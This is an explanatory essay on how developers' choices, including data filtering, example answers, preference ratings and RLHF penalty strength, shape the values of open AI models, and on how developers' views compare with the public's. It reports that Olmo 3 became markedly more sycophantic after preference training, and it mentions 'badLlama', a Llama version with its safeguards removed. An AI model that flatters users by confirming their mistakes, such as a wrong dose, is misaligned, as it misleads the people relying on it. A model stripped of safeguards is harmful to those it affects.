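# Whose Values Open Source AI Serves: Developers, Communities and Users Who Do Not Program

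## What is open source AI, and who belongs to its community?

Open source AI is the practice of releasing an artificial intelligence model so that anyone may use, study, change and share it. The name comes from open source software, whose developers publish a program's code under a licence that lets others rework it. The idea fits AI models less well, because a chatbot's replies depend mostly on billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read the way a programmer reads a word processor's code to find the line causing a fault.

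Those numbers are the model weights, which a language model uses in a long series of calculations to turn a user's text into a reply. Training sets the weights. A program compares the model's output with the text it should have produced, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the result, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss model with 70 billion weights. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can be harmless or harmful. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who fine-tunes a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics until it writes in his style. It also mentions "badLlama", a version of Meta's Llama model without its safeguards.

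*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with developers from 14 open language model projects and divides a model's life into three stages. Pre-training, the most expensive, teaches the model grammar and general knowledge from a large amount of text. In post-training, the developers train the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep a certain tone. They show it worked examples and often collect preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person or another model preferred. Reuse begins once the developers upload the finished model and outsiders start to adapt it or build products on it.

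### What developers release and what they keep

A release may include nearly everything from those stages or very little. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) sorts the material into weights, data (including preference data) and pipeline, which means the code and documentation for each step of training and testing. Its examples of fully closed models, which people can reach only through a service that the company controls, include OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus. Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download, but their developers do not release the training data. A smaller group publishes all three parts, including Apertus, Pythia from the research collective EleutherAI, and OLMo from the American institute Ai2. OLMo releases are unusually complete. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists weights, full training data, code,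 training logs and thousands of intermediate snapshots.

Downloads have shifted towards models whose developers withhold training data. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and had annotators examine 2,875 of the most downloaded ones. Up to 2022, 79.3% of downloads went to models whose developers disclosed training data that others could obtain. By 2025 the share was about 39%, and models without such disclosure drew more downloads than those with it for the first time. Downloads had also moved from small text classifiers towards large systems that generate text or images, so the fall does not prove that any given developer became more secretive.

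Developers have legal and commercial reasons to withhold data. Zingg and colleagues point out that publishing scraped text lets anyone search it for copyrighted or personal material, which exposes the developer to lawsuits. Nobel and colleagues stress that outsiders with only the weights of Llama 2 could tinker with the model but could not have used it to build a rival to Llama 3.

For questions about values, the preference data matter more than their small size suggests, because they are the closest thing to a record of whose judgement the model learned to imitate. Xu and colleagues publish their preference data and their charter, the written list of principles that guided part of the post-training. They count "open values" as a fifth kind of openness, alongside weights, data, code and recipes. Publishing the charter lets outsiders read the principles but does not by itself give them a part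 in writing them.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has looked after the reference definition of open source software for over 25 years, issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after a drafting process that critics still dispute. To qualify, a system must come with four freedoms:

- to use it for any purpose, without asking permission
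- to study how it works and inspect its components
- to modify it for any purpose, including to change its output
- to share it, modified or not, for any purpose

The freedom to modify a system is of little use without the materials to do it, so the definition also requires "the preferred form to make modifications". Developers must supply the weights and other settings, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls data information, meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

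To provide data information, developers must list any training data that is public or obtainable and say where to get it, but they need only describe the data they cannot share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends this rule with the example of medicine, where the law may permit developers to train on patient records but forbid them to pass the records on. It argues that a stricter rule would keep open source AI out of such fields. Zingg and colleagues find the rule too loose, and call a model's data open only if its developers publish all or most of it.

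When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo passed, while Llama 2 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral failed. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research project, would probably pass if its legal terms were changed.

The definition does not require a model to behave in any particular way. The Open Source Initiative says that it does not guide or enforce ethical or responsible development, which it regards as a separate conversation. A model could therefore satisfy every clause and still give answers that most of its users would reject.

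### Open process and open use

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, also distinguish between process openness, which means others can see how the developers made a model and repeat the work, and use openness, which means others may do what they like with the model. In ordinary software the two usually occur together, because anyone who has the source code can read it. People can't read a model's weights in the same way, and Choksi and colleagues found models with each combination of process and use openness.

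| Model | Process | Use | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneformer (analyses gene activity) | open | open | Published method and materials, permissive licence |
| OrangeMix (draws anime images) | open | restricted | Detailed technical account, but a licence that limits uses |
| Whisper-large-v2 (turns speech into text) | closed | open | Permissive licence, but OpenAI shares neither training data nor training code |
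| Llama 3 8B (writes text) | closed | restricted | No training data; Meta limits use by very large companies and bars training other models on the outputs |

Some of these labels overstate how open the models are. Choksi and colleagues define process openness as having what is needed to replicate a model "bit-for-bit". Yet they record a Geneformer user asking for the original data because only a processed version was online, and OrangeMix's maker admits that many of its ingredients draw on a leaked model. According to Zingg and colleagues, even with the same code and data, training a leading model twice does not produce the same weights. Process openness is therefore better treated as a matter of degree. Use openness can also be unclear. Apertus 1.5 has a permissive licence, but the download page first records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

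How much openness people need depends on what they want to do. In *What should open source AI mean?* by Brooks, Craven and colleagues (2025), a roundtable from the software company Red Hat, the computer scientist Walter Scheirer argues that a campaign group wanting its own assistant needs only the weights, while researchers who study how a model works also need the data. Jason Brooks adds that only the largest organisations could retrain a language model from scratch, though individuals and small projects do modify finished ones. Both are thinking of people who can modify a model themselves or have someone who can do it for them.

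### Who counts as the community

Choksi and colleagues refer to communities of software developers when they describe the older software movement. The Open Source Initiative's *How was Open Source AI defined?* includes a broader range of people. It lists six groups with a stake in the definition: those who make systems, write licences, regulate, work with a system under a licence, consume a system's output, or are affected by one without choosing to interact with it. The fifth group, "End Users", includes a student who writes a report with a chatbot. The Initiative says such a person "does not seek to study, use, modify, or share the system".

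On that description, end users exercise none of the four freedoms. The definition's preamble still lists them among the people who should enjoy the autonomy and transparency that open source brings, but it does not explain how end users gain autonomy from freedoms that other people exercise.

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the groups. A community health worker in a rural district uses a chat app on her phone, built on an adapted open model, to ask about symptoms and doses.

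The core developers, say a consortium of universities, trained the original model and decided to release it. They chose the data and the charter, and they have never heard of the district. Contributors worked on the project without controlling it. One corrected test questions in the local language, another fixed a bug in the training code, and a third was paid by the hour to compare answers. Linåker and colleagues found that participation in such projects is selective and centralised in the early stages and broadens mainly after release, when the core developers have already made the most expensive choices.

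Downstream developers modify the released weights. In this case, one group compresses them to run on a cheap server, and a start-up then fine-tunes them on national treatment guidelines. Compression is a large part of downstream work. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. The deployer is the charity that runs the app. It chose this version of the model, wrote the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and decides when to update.

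The health worker is a non-developer user. She has the same legal right as anyone else to download the original weights and change them, but she has no means of doing so and can use the model only through a text box.

Other people are involved without ever seeing the app. Some supplied data, knowingly or not, such as people who described their illnesses on a web forum. Others, above all patients, are affected by the app without using it. A mother whose child receives the dose the app suggested has more at stake than anyone who helped make the app. The Open Source Initiative puts content creators and people who have had a loan application turned down into one category, "Subjects". It helps to separate people who supplied data from people affected by the results, because the forum writers would object to developers taking their words, while the mother would object to what the model does.

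These are roles, and one person can hold several. A programmer at the start-up may also be a patient in the district.

### Intentions, preferences, interests and values

Even if everyone agreed that the app should serve the health worker, it would be unclear what serving her means. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system might follow, starting with literal instructions. Four of them are enough to show the difficulty.

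A user's intention is what she means by a request, even if she words it clumsily. Her revealed preference is what her choices show, such as which of two drafts she picks. Preference data usually consist of choices like this. Her interest is what is good for her, whether or not she asks for it. Values are harder to define. Gabriel treats them as beliefs, held by a person or a society, about what is good and what people ought to do. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls his wording too vague to put into practice and offers a narrower definition: criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. Under either definition, clicks alone are not enough to identify someone's values.

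Now suppose the health worker realises that yesterday she told a mother to give her child twice the correct dose of a medicine. She asks the app for a short message telling the mother to halve the dose from tonight. She intends the message to be brief and correct. The app offers two drafts, and she taps the longer one, which thanks the mother warmly for her care, so her preference differs from her request. Her interest, at least as far as her job goes, might call for advice to ring her supervisor before she puts anything in writing. Thinking it over that evening, she believes the mother had a right to know about the mistake and the symptoms to watch for, even if she loses her job for saying so. Her intention, preference, interest and values each point to a different reply, and a model that learned only from her tap would learn to write warmly.

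Gabriel finds problems with intentions, preferences, interests and values. Intentions can rest on bad information or aim at harm. People prefer things that hurt them, they have preferences about how others should live, and those who have had little learn to want little. Interests are more objective, but stealing may be in someone's interest even though they have no right to do it. Values can include justice and rights, which the other three miss, but people disagree about values, so somebody has to choose whose to use.

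Preferences are still useful evidence of what people value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences can stand in for values but should not be the goal themselves. That seems right for the health worker. Her tap reflected one thing she cares about, kindness, but left out honesty. A model that matches what a group of people click on may still be far from what they would stand by, and the principles they endorse in a survey may be a poor guide to which answers they would pick.

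All four targets also belong to one person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether only the user should count, or whether developers should find ways to consider other people's preferences, goals and well-being too. In the example, the mother wants the truth, the charity may want cautious wording that protects it from lawsuits, the start-up may want an app that people enjoy using, and the consortium may want a model that suits programmers on several continents. The same released weights reach all of them, and the default behaviour stays the same until somebody with the means changes it. When these groups want different things, who decides how the released model behaves, and who should?

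## How do developers' values get into a model that anyone can download?

Linåker and colleagues found that outsiders mostly join an open project after its release. By then the core developers have made at least six choices that affect what the model says to someone like the health worker. Few of these seem to be about values at the time, because an engineer who discards badly written web pages or picks a popular dataset is usually just trying to build a more capable model.

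Outsiders can see more of these choices in some releases than in others. The table compares an open-weight release, such as Llama 4, with a fully open one, such as OLMo.

| Choice | Who makes it | Visible with weights only | Visible with data and code too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which texts to keep | Core developers | A general description at most | The texts or their sources, and the filters |
| Which example answers to train on | Core developers, or whoever made a dataset they reuse | Usually a summary | The examples |
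| Who or what rates answers, and by what instructions | Core developers, sometimes through a contractor | Usually very little | The rated pairs, but not always the instructions or who the raters were |
| Which charter or judge model scores answers | Core developers | Only what they choose to publish | The judge's name and usually its prompt |
| What the model refuses | Core developers | The refusals themselves, by trial and error | The examples that taught them |
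| Which default instructions come with the model | Core developers, then the deployer | The default text, but not the deployer's changes | The same |

### From raw text to default instructions

Developers start by gathering web pages, books and code, then use rules to filter out duplicates, spam and text they consider poor or harmful. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open models, Ai2's Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About one pre-training document in 20 had a political leaning, and every dataset had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The datasets barely overlap and went through different filters, yet they leaned the same way on all eight policy issues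 tested. That suggests the leaning comes mainly from the English-language web, and that filtering changes its strength more than its direction.

Next, the developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Someone has to decide what counts as a good answer to a question about abortion, or whether the model should answer at all. Olmo 3's example answers contain less political content than its pre-training text, but that content is more lopsided. Ceron and colleagues classed 2.27% of the answers as left-leaning and 0.36% as right-leaning.

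The next step is rating, in which people or models compare answers. Their instructions might tell them to put accuracy before warmth, or might leave that choice to them. A published dataset shows which answer won but often not why, so it would include the health worker's tap but not her second thoughts.

Some developers, including the Apertus team, use a model to score responses against a charter. A principle such as "be respectful" is open to interpretation, so the scores depend on how that model applies it.

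Refusals come from the same materials, mostly from example answers that decline a request and from ratings that favor declining. Users can learn what a model refuses by asking it, but they can't easily tell whether the developers intended a refusal or whether it came from training on someone else's dataset.

Default instructions are the easiest of the six to change because they are ordinary text, but their effect depends on the earlier training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 to lean towards Democrats' or Republicans' usual answers to survey questions, then told each one in the prompt to choose the other side's answer. After two stages of training, versions that had stayed neutral throughout switched 58% of the answers tested, compared with 14% for versions that had leaned Democratic throughout and 2% for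 those that had leaned Republican. A deployer's instructions to correct a model's leaning may therefore work on some models and hardly at all on others.

### How 71% of the ratings becomes nearly all of the answers

The standard mathematics shows why adding more raters may not make the model more representative, even though ratings look like the most democratic of these steps.

Suppose raters compare two replies to the health worker's request. Reply X is warm and vague about the mistake, while reply Y states it plainly. Group A supplies 85% of the ratings and prefers X 80% of the time. Group B, perhaps people from districts like hers, supplies the other 15% and prefers X 20% of the time.

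Developers commonly fit such data with the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each answer a score r, called its reward, and predicts how often raters will prefer one answer to the other:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(X) − r(Y))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, which rises towards 100% as X's lead grows. The formula has no term for who is rating, so only the pooled rate matters, 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. A reward gap of ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.90, predicts that rate.

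The developers then train the language model to give answers with high reward, and subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out the exact solution to this problem. For two answers, and with β as the strength of the penalty, it comes to:

odds of X after training = odds of X before training × exp((r(X) − r(Y)) / β)

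If the model starts with even odds of giving X or Y and β is 0.1, the trained model gives X exp(8.95), or about 7,700, times as often as Y. Group B, which prefers Y four times out of five, will almost never see it.

The jump comes from dividing by β, the penalty strength. At a β of 1, the model would give X 71% of the time, the same as the ratings, and at 0.5 it would give X 86% of the time. At 0.1, the formula raises the original odds, 2.45 to one, to the tenth power. The training objective rewards the model for giving the higher-scoring answer as often as the penalty allows, not for reproducing the raters' split. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that with no penalty, the best policy is to give the higher-scoring answer every time.

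Recruiting more raters from group B changes the model's answers little at first. If the group's share of the ratings rose from 15% to 25%, the pooled rate would fall to 65% and Y would appear about once in 490 answers. Even if the share reached 45%, the model would give X 77% of the time.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a starting model's strong bias can outweigh the raters' preferences. If the model initially gave X only 1% of the time, then at a penalty strength of 1 it would end up giving X about 2.4% of the time, even though 71% of the ratings favoured X.

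The 7,700 figure follows from the formula for one prompt and two fixed replies. In real training, a model can write a third reply that is both warm and frank, or answer differently when the prompt shows that the question comes from a rural clinic. Developers also usually stop training well before the theoretical optimum. However, the formula can understate what group B loses, because it gives a mild preference for pleasant wording the same weight as a mother's strong wish to know what happened to her child.

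Liu and colleagues tested something close to this example on real models. They took US survey questions on which two groups, divided by party, education or religion, gave different majority answers, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, using five sequences of training methods. Under all five, the models' answers to questions covered in training were more one-sided than the training data. Their answers to new questions leaned the same way, but less strongly.

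Training on example answers alone produced the effect, so maximising a reward can't be the whole cause. Letting the models reason before answering brought their answers much closer to the actual proportions. The experiment treats each group's majority answer as the view of the whole group, which simplifies people a good deal.

### When a model acquires its values

If example answers can do this much on their own, the ratings may matter less than people assume. To test this, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families at intervals during post-training. They asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classed every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed, and its labels matched the researchers' on 92% of a sample they checked by hand.

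The example answers had a large and early effect. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, hardly changed in neutrality but became more supportive of immigration. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. People generally choose either dataset to teach a model to follow instructions, without thinking about immigration.

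Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular sets of preference data and report minimal further drift. The change was small for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the method, but larger for climate change, where it rose by as much as 0.27. They attribute the minimal drift to the datasets, in which the better and worse answers differ mostly in style and length and seldom in the position they take.

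To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supporting answers were marked as better, direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53. A method that uses a reward model and penalises movement away from the starting point left that support unchanged. Weakening the penalty allowed more movement, as the formula above predicts. Preference training can evidently change a model's values, but the paired answers in the usual data often differ too little in values for it to have much effect.

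Bhatia and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of post-training from those of earlier training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked the models which side had acted more justifiably. After post-training, six of the seven model families shifted towards the developer's country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most, from roughly neutral on China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to one.

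Much of that result comes from Qwen. The other three Chinese models ended near neutral or slightly against China. A split at least as uneven as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight, although a test that also counts the size of the shifts gives stronger support. The title goes further than the experiment can support. Bladon and Bent compared models before and after post-training, which also consists largely of data, and did not look at who chose that data or why. They also accept that the base models may have had leanings that a forced choice did not reveal.

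Christian and colleagues found such leanings in reward models, which developers train on preference data to score answers. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama preferred "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama favoured words about individual achievement and those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships. The same difference appeared in the underlying language models before any post-training.

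They then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early and then stopped closing. Roughly 100,000 or more comparisons substantially reduced the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not between Qwen and either of them. A team that downloads a base model and collects its own ratings is therefore still working partly with the values of whoever made the base model.

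Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, help explain why the evidence seems mixed, though they studied arbitrary choices, not moral ones. They asked each public version of Olmo 3 to pick, for example, a random butterfly, then asked again in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing one for a birthday invitation. Favourite answers that stayed the same across settings were nearly as common after pre-training (9.8% of questions) as at the end of post-training (12.6%). Favourites that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

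Ceron and colleagues found a similar continuity in politics. The Olmo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, but less clearly. Its stances correlated closely with those in its training data across eight issues, but this does not prove that changing the data would change the model.

It seems most likely that pre-training leaves leanings that are hard to remove, and that post-training, especially the example answers, largely determines which of them a user sees and how strongly. Most of the direct evidence comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights, so the relative influence of the two stages may differ in the largest models.

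### Values from other people's models

Open projects seldom write all their example answers or collect all their ratings themselves. According to *OpenDataArena* (2025), most new open datasets for post-training rework older ones or consist of answers from stronger models. This saves a lot of money, and it means people outside the project may have helped make the six choices in the table.

Olmo 3 is a good example because Ai2 published so much about it. Its preference data contain about 260,000 pairs of answers, and *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes where they came from. For 125,000 pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from one of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models and the rejected answer from a Qwen 3 model about one-fiftieth its size. No person or AI judge compared the two, since the method assumes that the larger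 model's answer is better. A GPT model from OpenAI judged another 125,000 pairs, and the last 10,000 are longer conversations.

The developers knew that this method could bring in unwanted preferences. Their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), notes that GPT judges tend to favour long answers and that larger models write them, so the team limited the difference in length between paired answers in the chat data. Other preferences are harder to detect than length. *Sycophantic Agreement* found that Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after preference training. The rate rose more with training on the Qwen pairs alone than on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The health worker's app could therefore be more likely to confirm a wrong dose she has suggested.

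Preferences can also shift on subjects that the data barely mention. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked Olmo 3 to choose a sauce at each stage of its training. Pesto rose from 5% of answers in the base model to 27% after training on example answers and 67% after preference training, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. A search of the preference data for product recommendations found almost no brands. The search could not rule out indirect associations, but it is very unlikely that anyone at Ai2 intended to promote pesto.

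Liu and colleagues tested the same kind of transfer with political and religious opinions. They had opinionated versions of Llama 3.1 answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of school mathematics problems. They then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models moved towards the opinions of the Llama version that had written the answers in every combination they tried, including when the two models came from different developers.

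Researchers call this subliminal learning, and they disagree about how general it is. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If so, full fine-tuning would carry less risk, but LoRA is popular with the small projects that rely most on other models' answers for training.

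Developers who want to avoid inherited values first have to know where their data came from. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) examined 83 post-training datasets and found that the connections between them were largely undocumented. In one, 46% of the content was redundant because its makers had also included a larger collection that already contained it. Ai2's Olmo 3 team avoided training directly on Llama's answers because of Meta's licence, yet *Model Maps* (2026) found possible licence violations several steps further back in the data's history, along with many sources that originated with OpenAI. Outsiders could trace these only because Ai2 had published its data. People who download Llama 4 or Qwen 3 have no comparable record to search.

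## How far do developers and other people differ in what they want from AI?

Values that reach a model through reused data would matter little if developers and everyone else wanted the same things from it. It is hard to check whether they do, because studies tend to measure only one or two of three separate things: what developers want, how models behave and what the public wants.

### Scoring a model's opinions

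A widely used method gives a model the questions from an opinion poll and compares its answers with the public's. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) did this with polls of Americans. Poll answers usually have an order, from "a great deal" down to "not at all", so a fair measure has to treat a near miss as better than a distant one. The study therefore uses the Wasserstein distance. To picture it, imagine moving people along the scale until their answers are spread like the model's, in as few steps as possible. The distance is the average number of steps per person. The score for a question is then:

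score = 1 − (Wasserstein distance / largest possible distance)

Suppose a question has four ordered options, the public splits evenly among them, and the model always picks the last. A quarter of the public is three steps from the model's answer, a quarter is two steps away, a quarter is one step away, and a quarter agrees with it, so the average distance is 1.5 steps. The largest possible distance is 3, so the score is 0.5.

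The example also shows two weaknesses in the score. If the model always picked the third option instead, the distance would fall to 1 and the score would rise to 0.67, so a model can improve its score just by giving blander answers. And if half the public chose the first option and half the last, the original model would still score 0.5, even though a country split into two camps is very different from one with a spread of views.

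The score also doesn't measure how people want to be helped. A model could give the same answers as people in the health worker's district on every poll question about religion and taxes, and still make the correct dose hard to find by surrounding it with pleasantries.

### Which Europeans the models resemble

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used a similar score to find out whose views today's models are closest to. The human answers come from the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put the survey's questions on values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and measured how far each person's answer was from the model's most frequent one.

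When a model has a single answer, the average of those individual distances equals the Wasserstein distance. But Wightman and colleagues divide by the number of options rather than the number of steps between the first and the last. The example above would score 0.625 on their scale, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from the American polls.

People who were richer, better educated or in white-collar jobs were closer to the models. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who felt least comfortable. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, the social group furthest below the average, and Swedes scored 0.090 higher than Bulgarians. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to have a similar mix of incomes, education and other characteristics, the differences between countries hardly shrank. Privilege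 alone doesn't explain every result, since people living on farms or in the countryside scored above average and women scored slightly higher than men.

These differences are small. One step on a five-point question is worth 0.2, so the income gap is about a fifth of a step. Scores differed more between models, whose averages ran from 0.58 to 0.75, than across any of the social divisions. Some of that range may arise because the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to choose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues concluded that some groups' tendency to give extreme answers could not explain the main social gaps.

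Groups that were far from one model were generally far from the others too, including the models from DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. These results therefore give little evidence that open models, as released, better represent the people whom closed models represent badly.

Some of the gaps probably come from questions about gay rights and gender equality, where most of the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. A religious conservative might disagree with a model on both subjects but still be happy with how it explains a prescription. The scores also don't show what the developers think, because a model can pick up opinions that nobody intended, as Olmo 3 did with pesto.

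### Asking the people who build AI

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, gave the same survey to 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers of the kind who label training data for pay, and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed people who failed more than one attention check, the three groups had 516, 607 and 140 people.

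First, everyone picked the five values they considered most important for AI from a list of 12. In the census-matched group, 76% picked safety, and more than 60% picked each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were less likely than this group to pick safety and performance, and more likely to pick fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity.

Participants then rated seven of the values in specific settings, such as a clinic that predicts disease or a company that recommends films. Practitioners rated most of these values, including fairness, lower than other people did. Evidently people can rank fairness near the top of a list and still think the whole list matters less than other people do. Ratings were typically about 0.8, and after adjusting for background, practitioners' ratings were 0.06 to 0.10 lower on five of the seven values.

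The groups agreed much more when Jakesch and colleagues asked them to choose between values. Majorities in all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. Once the analysis controlled for politics, gender and other background factors, practitioners did not differ clearly from the public on any of the five trade-offs.

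Of the practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched group, and Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this accounts for about 27% of the gap over fairness. They attribute about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings in general to the shortage of women and Black respondents among them. If those estimates are right, hiring a more representative workforce would narrow the gaps but leave most of each in place.

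The best-known recent comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and, according to eWeek, 1,013 experts. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, 11% were more excited and 51% were more concerned. According to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

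Those large gaps are in what people expect to happen, and people with opposite forecasts can still want the same thing from AI. Pew's two groups were closer in what they wanted. Both wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. The Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the report, notes that both were also sceptical of AI's role in news and elections. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) describes another comparison, in which US voters and AI experts both favoured regulation, though the voters thought large-scale risks were more likely and more serious.

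*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a newer survey, from 2025, of 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public. Most respondents lived in Europe.

| View | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is negative now | 46% | 83% |
| AI's effect on society will be negative in the longer term | 51% | 77% |
| AI brings no net benefit in any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |
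| Against training on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent | 64% | 90% |
| In favour of such training | 31% | 4% |

Practitioners were again the more positive group, yet half of them expected AI to do more harm than good, which does not fit Pew's finding that experts are optimistic. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different people. Loakman and Lin recruited through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of their "public" worked in technology outside AI, so the 83% figure is not a reliable estimate for Europeans in general.

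The copyright result matters most here because it concerns a practice developers could stop. Most practitioners sided with the public, but nearly a third did not. Loakman and Lin point out a possible conflict of interest, since freely available data helps practitioners publish and ship products faster, while some of the people who wrote the data fear for their jobs. The two groups named similar areas where AI does good or harm, and the biggest worry overall was the reliability of information.

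### How well this evidence fits open source developers

The practitioners in these surveys work on AI in general. Jakesch and colleagues recruited most of theirs through Twitter and the rest inside one large technology company. Pew's experts, as Loakman and Lin describe them, were US residents who had published on AI. Some practitioners may well have released open models, but the results do not show how their views compare with those of the others.

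It is hard to guess how open source developers differ from other people in what they want from AI. People who give a model away may care more than their peers about access and autonomy, and less about restricting harmful uses. Yet an academic consortium, a start-up hoping to sell support and a hobbyist who makes an anime model have little in common apart from releasing their models. Evidence is also missing for developers of closed models. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which compared researchers' and the public's views on whether AI could have experiences, recommends separate surveys of the people who build the most advanced systems.

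Two other surveys are closer to the subject. One was of contributors to the open chatbot project OpenAssistant, and the other was of Swiss residents about the principles behind Apertus. Neither directly compares core developers with the people who use their model.

Developers' personal opinions may also be a poor guide to what they do at work. A researcher who believes strongly in consent may still train on scraped text because the project has no budget for licences. Surveys of practitioners therefore give a rough idea of developers' views but a much weaker idea of the decisions they make.

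### What users ask for

The evidence about users is better. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, about what they wanted from language models, and the 8,011 conversations they then held with 21 models, nine of them openly available. Participants began each conversation by rating answers from up to four models. The study took place in late 2023, so the models are long out of date, though what people want from them may have changed less.

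Participants scored the importance of various model qualities from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged only 54, and those scores varied widely. This complicates the poll-based scores, because many people apparently don't mind if a model's opinions differ from theirs, as long as it is accurate and helpful.

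Even so, no model was most people's first choice. In the US sample, the most popular model would win 45% of the time against three others chosen at random, well above the 25% expected by chance. Rankings also changed with the participants and the subject. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model rose seven places among participants from Africa, and a Llama model fell seven among those from Asia. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of only 100 people gave very noisy rankings, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

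They also simulated a small panel choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to choose models that suited the US sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Panels of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better models for the population on average than representative panels did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which a developer who checked only the average would miss.

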